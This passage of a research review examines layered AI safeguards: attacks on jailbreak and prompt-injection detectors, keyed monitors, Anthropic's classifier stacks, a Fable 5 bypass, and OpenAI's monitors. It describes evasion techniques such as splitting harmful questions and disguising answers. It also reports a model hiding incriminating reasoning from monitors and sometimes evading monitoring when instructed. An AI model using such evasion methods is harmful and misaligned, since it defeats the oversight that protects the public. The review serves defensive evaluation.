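An attacker with detailed feedback can target several layers at once. Research on image classifiers showed this years before chatbots. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and by 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to detect such images. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak detectors could be combined into a strong one.

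Researchers combined three detectors designed by different teams, any of which could reject an image. An attacker with full knowledge of the system used an optimization program to search for the smallest change that would fool the classifier and all three detectors. Without detectors, the change needed averaged 0.11 on the researchers' scale. With all three, it averaged 0.18, about 60% larger but still too small for a person to notice.

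One reason is that attacks transferred between detectors, although very unevenly. Each row below gives the share of images made to fool one detector that also fooled the others:

| Images made to fool | Also fooled Gong's | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

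The other two detectors would have added a lot of protection against images designed to fool only Feinman's. But an attacker who knows about all three has no reason to target only one.

He and colleagues also tested defenses whose parts were meant to complement each other. One reduced the number of colors in an image to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothed the image to remove large changes to a few. On pictures of handwritten digits, fooling the combined system took a change 23% larger than fooling the color reduction alone. On small color photographs, fooling the combined system took a smaller change than fooling the color reduction alone. These results measure the size of a change rather than an attack success rate, so they don't translate directly into numbers for a language model.

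*ATHENA* (2020) still argued for combining weak defenses, but in large and varied collections whose members could complement one another, because two or three would rarely stop every kind of attacker. The record of individual defenses was discouraging, however. In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen recently published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

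Several of the same researchers found a similar pattern in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defenses addressed jailbreaks, and others addressed prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. The researchers chose the attack that seemed best suited to each defense and ran it with a lot of computing power. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Circuit breaking, which had done well in its original tests, failed every time.

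More than 500 participants in an online competition attacked some of the same systems. On a selected group of tests, in each case at least one participant succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A low success rate from one program can therefore reflect a limited attack rather than a strong defense. McKenzie and colleagues similarly caution that a time-limited exercise with human testers, such as the one Anthropic ran on its Constitutional Classifiers, could miss attacks that take longer to develop.

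Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, and report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. But they designed the study to test defenses one at a time, so its main results don't show how much more work an attacker must do to break a combination. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

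### Attacking a model and its monitor together

Four of the defenses in that study were detectors placed around a model, so a successful attack had to both fool the detector and make the model carry out the hidden instruction. The search program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors, including Prompt Guard and a commercial service from Google, and 71% against the fourth.

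Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, got a much better result for the defender. Their monitor first identifies the passages that most influenced what an agent is about to do. A language model then compares those passages with a list of rules about what counts as an injected instruction. The researchers adapted two automated attacks to target the agent's model and the monitor at the same time, and tested them on a code-completion task:

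| Attack | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| First automated attack (TAP) | 60% | 8% |
| Second automated attack (PAIR) | 55% | 6% |
| Four handwritten attempts to mislead the monitor | 21% to 28% | 3% to 9% |

The monitor might be stronger because it uses a language model that reasons about a short passage, while most of the detectors in the other study were small classifiers. The attack could also have been weaker. The program tried to maximize the average of its scores for fooling the model and fooling the monitor. An attempt that completely fooled the model but not the monitor still got about half the maximum score, although it would achieve nothing in practice. A program that rewarded only attempts with high scores on both might do better. Wang and colleagues themselves say that resisting strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult. Running the more powerful search from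 the earlier study against this monitor would show which explanation is right.

### One strong layer or several weak ones?

If an attacker can beat weak layers one at a time, beating ten takes only ten times as much effort as beating one. A developer might then do better to put all its resources into a single layer that the attacker can't beat. Suppose the attacker can make 10,000 tries. Five layers that each take 1,000 tries to beat will all be beaten after about 5,000, while a single layer that takes 20,000 will probably stop the attacker. A simpler system is also easier to analyze, and extra components can interfere with one another or give an attacker more places to look for flaws.

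Two layers that each take an attacker 1,000 tries to get through will take about a million together if they fail independently and the attacker can't test them separately or practice elsewhere. Adding a second layer may also give a developer more protection than spending the same money on the first, because a layer usually gets harder to improve as its obvious weaknesses disappear.

Developers also can't be sure which layer is strong. Nasr and colleagues broke defenses that had looked nearly perfect, and the guard classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack stopped almost everything until a smaller attack of a different kind got past it. A second layer gives some protection if developers have misjudged the first.

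The best reply to the one-strong-layer argument is that a search takes time and can attract attention. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that the provider notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of remaining unnoticed after $n$ failures is

$$0.999^n$$

| Failed attempts | Chance of remaining unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
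| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Under this assumption, each layer that takes the attacker another 1,000 visible tries to beat cuts the chance of finishing by nearly two thirds. Layers can therefore multiply protection even when the attacker beats them one at a time, but they do so because the extra tries risk detection, not because the layers miss attacks independently.

This benefit disappears if the provider doesn't act on what it detects, or if a banned attacker can open another account. It also shrinks if the attacker practices on a substitute and so needs fewer attempts on the real system. The version of STACK that makes fewer attempts on the real system uses forty, which would nearly always go unnoticed in this example. Weak layers are more useful than one would expect from their miss rates when the provider can track and exclude attackers. The case for one strong layer is better for a model that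 anyone can download, because failed attempts alert no one.

### Defenses that rely on a secret

Practice is less useful to an attacker when a defense relies on something the attacker can't copy, and some defenses try to achieve this by hiding how they work. Nasr and colleagues tested two of them, Data Sentinel and MELON. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat while it reads suspicious text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the text has taken control of the model. Their attack got past it in every case by redirecting the model in ways the check did not detect. MELON runs an agent a second time on a different task and flags any action that appears in both runs. A search for attacks against MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about its method, and 95% of the time with the details.

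Cryptographers have long preferred systems that remain secure when everything except a key is public. A provider can replace a key more easily than a whole design, and two providers can use the same method with different keys. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, applied this idea to a monitor inside the model. A secret key determines a random direction in the space of the model's activations. The researchers fine-tune the model so that its activations point in this direction when it writes something harmful and in the opposite direction when it doesn't. For an activation $h$ and secret direction $w$, the monitor computes

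$$c = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

It averages this score over the answer, giving later words more weight, and flags the answer if the average is too high. An ordinary probe uses a direction that already exists in the model, so an attacker with a copy of the model can train a similar one, but a random direction is much harder to guess.

The researchers compared their monitor with a probe trained on the same data and with two guard classifiers. All four had a 1% false-alarm rate. An automated search wrote the attacks, either ignoring the monitor or practicing on a substitute for it. For the keyed monitor, the substitute used the same method with a different key. The share of harmful answers that escaped detection was:

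| Monitor | Attacker ignores the monitor | Attacker practices on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe | 75% | 93% |
| Keyed monitor | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the keyed monitor missed less than half as many harmful answers as any other monitor. But an attacker would do better to ignore the keyed monitor than to practice against the wrong key. If each attacker uses the better of the two approaches, 68% of harmful answers escape the keyed monitor, compared with 88% to 93% for the others, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one. The researchers say the keyed monitor's figure in the last column is lower because evading one key doesn't help with another. That would explain why practice is useless, but not why it makes the attack worse.

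Another test bears directly on whether layers multiply. The researchers looked for attacks that could escape four monitors with different keys. If each monitor missed 37% of attacks independently, all four would miss

$$0.37^4 \approx 1.9\%$$

Of 1,000 candidates, 16 (1.6%) escaped all four monitors. Six of those 16 also escaped a fifth monitor with a new key, almost exactly the 37% expected if escaping the first four didn't change the odds of escaping the fifth. With only 16 cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%. The four monitors were practice targets rather than a stack protecting one model, so the result suggests, but doesn't demonstrate, that the escape rates of keyed layers could multiply.

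All of these results assume that the attacker never learns whether the monitor flagged an answer. The provider can record a flagged answer and investigate the user later, but blocking it would reveal the flag and let the attacker search against the real key. A keyed monitor used this way helps with detection and investigation but doesn't stop the harmful answer from reaching the user. Aremu and colleagues did not test an attacker who can see when the monitor flags an answer.

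## How have layered systems in commercial use held up?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an unusually well-documented commercial stack, because the company attacked four successive versions and published the results. These guard classifiers stop Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block.

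### The first pair of classifiers

The 2025 system, which used one classifier on requests and another on answers, cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The 86% is the share of attacks that beat the model's own safety training, so the classifiers let through only about 5% of the attacks that the model missed. These figures don't show whether the model and the classifiers fail independently, because that would also require the classifiers' miss rate on attacks that the model refused.

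The pair increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a field.

Further testing exposed two weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scattered pieces of a harmful question through innocuous material and had the model put them together, so the input classifier received only the pieces. Other attacks had the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. The output classifier received this answer without the request that explained it. A combined attack got past both classifiers because neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone.

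The classifiers worked at different stages and came from different base models, but neither could compare the answer with the request. A third classifier that checked only the request or only the answer would have left the same gap. Both classifiers missed the same cases because of how the designers had divided the information between the layers, which is a different cause from a shared model or shared training data.

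Disguising the exchange also made the model less capable. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack left about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left very little. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

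### One classifier for the whole exchange

The replacement was a single exchange classifier, which checks the request and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier for this, without training it specifically for the new task.

They paid people to attack each system, a practice known as red-teaming, and gave them eight target questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They tested four systems in this way:

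| System | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-step cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and guard classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

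The exchange classifier had about 9 high-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts, compared with 19 for the pair. Four of the pair's 13 vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The system with one classifier did better than the system with two, which counts against judging a stack by its number of layers. But the systems differed in more than access to context. The single classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, which is why costs rose by half, and some of the improvement may come from its size. Giving the smaller output classifier the request as well would have separated the effect of context from the effect of model size.

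### What the small counts can show

The difference between 13 vulnerabilities and 2 is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is less vulnerable. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The final system had one vulnerability, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate, about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, includes the first pair's rate.

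The three later systems all check answers together with requests, and combined they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. A difference this large in their favor would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the redesign as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how the three systems compare with one another.

Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat every attempt as independent, when red-teamers build on their earlier attempts. The number of attempts also depends partly on the classifier, since Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their requests blocked.

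The protected model changed too. A newer model may refuse more attacks by itself, and the red-team results include those refusals. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the model change had little effect on the comparison between the first two systems, because earlier work had found that such a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on its classifiers. That is plausible, but testing both systems on the same model would have shown whether it was true.

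### The two-step cascade

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about one-third the size in front of the main one, which then had to check only about a tenth of the traffic. If running the main classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, the cascade costs about

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 0.43$$

units. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report. With newer base models and more efficient software, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

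The red-team results don't suggest that escalation made the system much weaker, even though fooling either classifier is enough to get through. The cascade had 8.8 vulnerabilities per million attempts, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. The attackers may also have had better conditions this time, because they received practice questions with scoring guides and the maximum reward rose to $35,000. But half of the target questions were new and the main classifier came from a newer model, so the cascade's effect is hard to isolate.

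No one in the rewards program found an attack on the cascade that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. McKenzie and colleagues also got past the layered safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The program's participants had therefore made more than half a million attempts without finding weaknesses that a better-equipped group could find, and the final system could also have weaknesses that its testers missed.

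### Adding a probe

The small classifier used the most compute of any part of the cascade, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which uses almost none.

Training it presented a problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer can begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious. The researchers instead gave the token at position $t$ the weight

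$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A low score during the harmless opening of a harmful answer then has almost no effect on training. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large one, as it should, since a single alarm would stop the answer.

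The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, none written by people whose work was in the training data. It did better than the small guard classifier and almost as well as the larger one. Probes that used activations from every depth of the network did best, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard classifiers did.

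### Evidence that the probe and the guard complement each other

Combining the probe with the larger guard classifier stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone. Combining the two guard classifiers brought only a modest improvement and used more compute. Differences in how the classifiers scored jailbreak attempts may explain this. The probe and the larger guard ranked those exchanges less similarly than the two guards did, even though the probe learned from the same exchanges as the guards, with labels supplied by another Constitutional Classifier.

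Lower correlation matters here even though neither layer has a veto. Suppose two scores contain errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. The error in their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance at a correlation of 0.9, but 25% at 0.5. A second score with different errors therefore improves the total more than an equally accurate score with similar errors.

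This is some of the best evidence from a commercial developer that different mechanisms complement each other, and it fits Yang's result for rules and language models. However, the researchers measured how the layers' scores correlated, not whether the layers missed the same attacks. Two layers can rank most attacks differently but fail on the same few. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, although equal weights worked nearly as well for combining the probe with the larger guard.

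A more serious limitation is that the exchanges were recorded from attacks on earlier systems, so no attacker had adjusted them to fool this probe and this guard together. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the model's output, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker got every prompt past an accurate probe by optimizing against its score. Anthropic's red-teamers worked through the ordinary programming interface, so their results apply to attackers with less information than that.

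### The final system

In the final design, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to the larger guard classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of their scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage. Because the probe itself uses almost no compute, the system uses about 0.055 units on the scale above, roughly an eighth of the cascade's 0.43. Anthropic estimates that protecting Claude Opus 4 with this system would add about 1% in compute.

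From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic but didn't control what users received. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the researchers' own version of the first pair refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system also flagged more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade. These comparisons are rough because the periods and the protected models differed.

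These rates are far below the false refusal rates on benchmarks such as JailbreakBench, because most requests to Claude don't resemble weapons questions. A biologist could encounter refusals at a much higher rate than the overall one.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. The vulnerability did not work on every one of the eight questions.

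Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. If a bug keeps an exchange from reaching the safeguards, it doesn't matter how good they are or how independent their errors are. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single fault bypasses several safeguards at once. Testing the classifiers alone wouldn't reveal it.

### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

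Anthropic's safeguards faced a public test in June 2026. The company had released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. Anthropic says it protects Fable 5 with safety training, classifiers, access controls, and monitoring that analyzes use afterward.

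Anthropic describes what followed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Three days after the release, the US government learned of their report and imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

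Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. It concluded that the bypass had given access to routine defensive work rather than to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming. Because Anthropic had trained the classifier against that technique, the 99% figure doesn't show how well the layered defenses would block a new one.

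Anthropic attributes the limited harm to what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only material that matters little. The margin provides some of the protection that another layer would, but it also causes false refusals for ordinary users. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. It also started with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

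"Critical" is the top level of a draft scale that Anthropic developed with partners after the incident, so a report of no critical jailbreaks does not rule out less serious ones. Ratings depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Reviewers can also raise a jailbreak's rating if it combines with other known weaknesses to create a much greater risk. This matters for layered defenses because two bypasses that each look minor could count as serious together.

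Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so Anthropic could run identical attacks on both and count how many succeed on Mythos 5 but fail on Fable 5. That would show how much Fable 5's additional safeguards contribute, without the change of model that complicates the earlier comparisons.

### OpenAI's and Google's safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the most elaborate layered systems in commercial use. The model's training is the first layer. Fast classifiers, some of which use the model's activations, then check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags it, a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's policies decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, classifiers that monitor activations can also pause an answer partway while a separate check runs. Outside the conversation, OpenAI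 can restrict or ban accounts.

When any of several fast classifiers can escalate a conversation to a slower model, an attacker has to evade all of them to keep the conversation from reaching that model. But the system blocks a conversation only if the slower model also flags it, so evading the slower model alone is enough.

OpenAI reports separate results for the first layer, the model without any outside safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On cybersecurity jailbreaks, the rates were 91.5% and 59%. The gap is partly due to the test's design, because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the result more convincing.

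For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", an unusually direct acknowledgment that layers can fail together. Separate training removes one possible cause of joint failure, but Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Both layers enforce OpenAI's policies, so an omission in a policy could affect both. The system card doesn't give a measured correlation between the layers' failures. It reports only end-to-end results for the two-step monitor, so readers can't tell which step caused a miss.

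OpenAI makes another argument that relies on multiplying probabilities, this time across requests. It is less concerned about a single harmful answer than about sustained help, because someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored advice. If each harmful request had an independent 10% chance of success, five in a row would succeed only once in 100,000 tries. The argument fails against a universal jailbreak, because the same method works on every question. An attacker can also retry failed requests, so the argument depends on OpenAI noticing and banning persistent offenders.

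Improving one layer may also make another less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor but is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which some of the company's monitors use to detect the model's own misbehavior. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Misbehavior by the model is a different threat from jailbreaks, but these results are another reason to retest the whole stack whenever the model changes.

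Google (2026) describes safety filters and conditional system instructions as additional layers outside its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the coverage of its safeguards separately from their robustness to attack, for cybersecurity and weapons. Developers should keep these evaluations separate because a safeguard can recognize plain requests in every harmful category and still fail on disguised ones.

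### What outside testers found

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so misses fell by about half. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These results combine the model's refusals with blocks by other layers. They can't be compared with OpenAI's scores for the model alone, because the requests were different.

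Four private organizations also tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told them which stage of the stack had blocked an attempt, the same information that McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack depended on. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This result is encouraging because that information made the test harder to pass, but OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the testers made. Its own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

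Groups including the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model. Anthropic reports that none found a universal jailbreak. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the original and the updated safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

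The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is more cautious. It states that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. It also compares two models released six months apart and reports that, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. That extra effort is valuable to a provider that can detect and ban attackers, even if someone eventually succeeds. But the comparison covers whole systems, so it doesn't show whether the difference came from better training, a better classifier or the combination.

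### Which failures the developers report

Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, noted that some developers and outside researchers had begun estimating the remaining risk based on both individual controls and "their effectiveness in combination".

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to reporting the data needed to test whether layers fail independently. They give attack success rates for the probe and the guard classifiers, separately and in combination, and the correlation between their scores, but not the share of attacks that each pair missed together. OpenAI's system card has results for the model alone and for larger parts of the stack, without the overlap between them. Anthropic's accounts of Fable 5 describe the layers and the outcome of attacks on the system, but not how often two named layers missed the same attack.

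Developers may have measured more than they publish. OpenAI says its internal safeguards report contains details that could help attackers. Some secrecy is reasonable, but a developer could still run every layer on the same recorded attacks, including those an earlier layer had blocked, and publish only the totals. Readers could use those totals to calculate the correlation between the layers' misses without learning how any layer had responded to a particular prompt.
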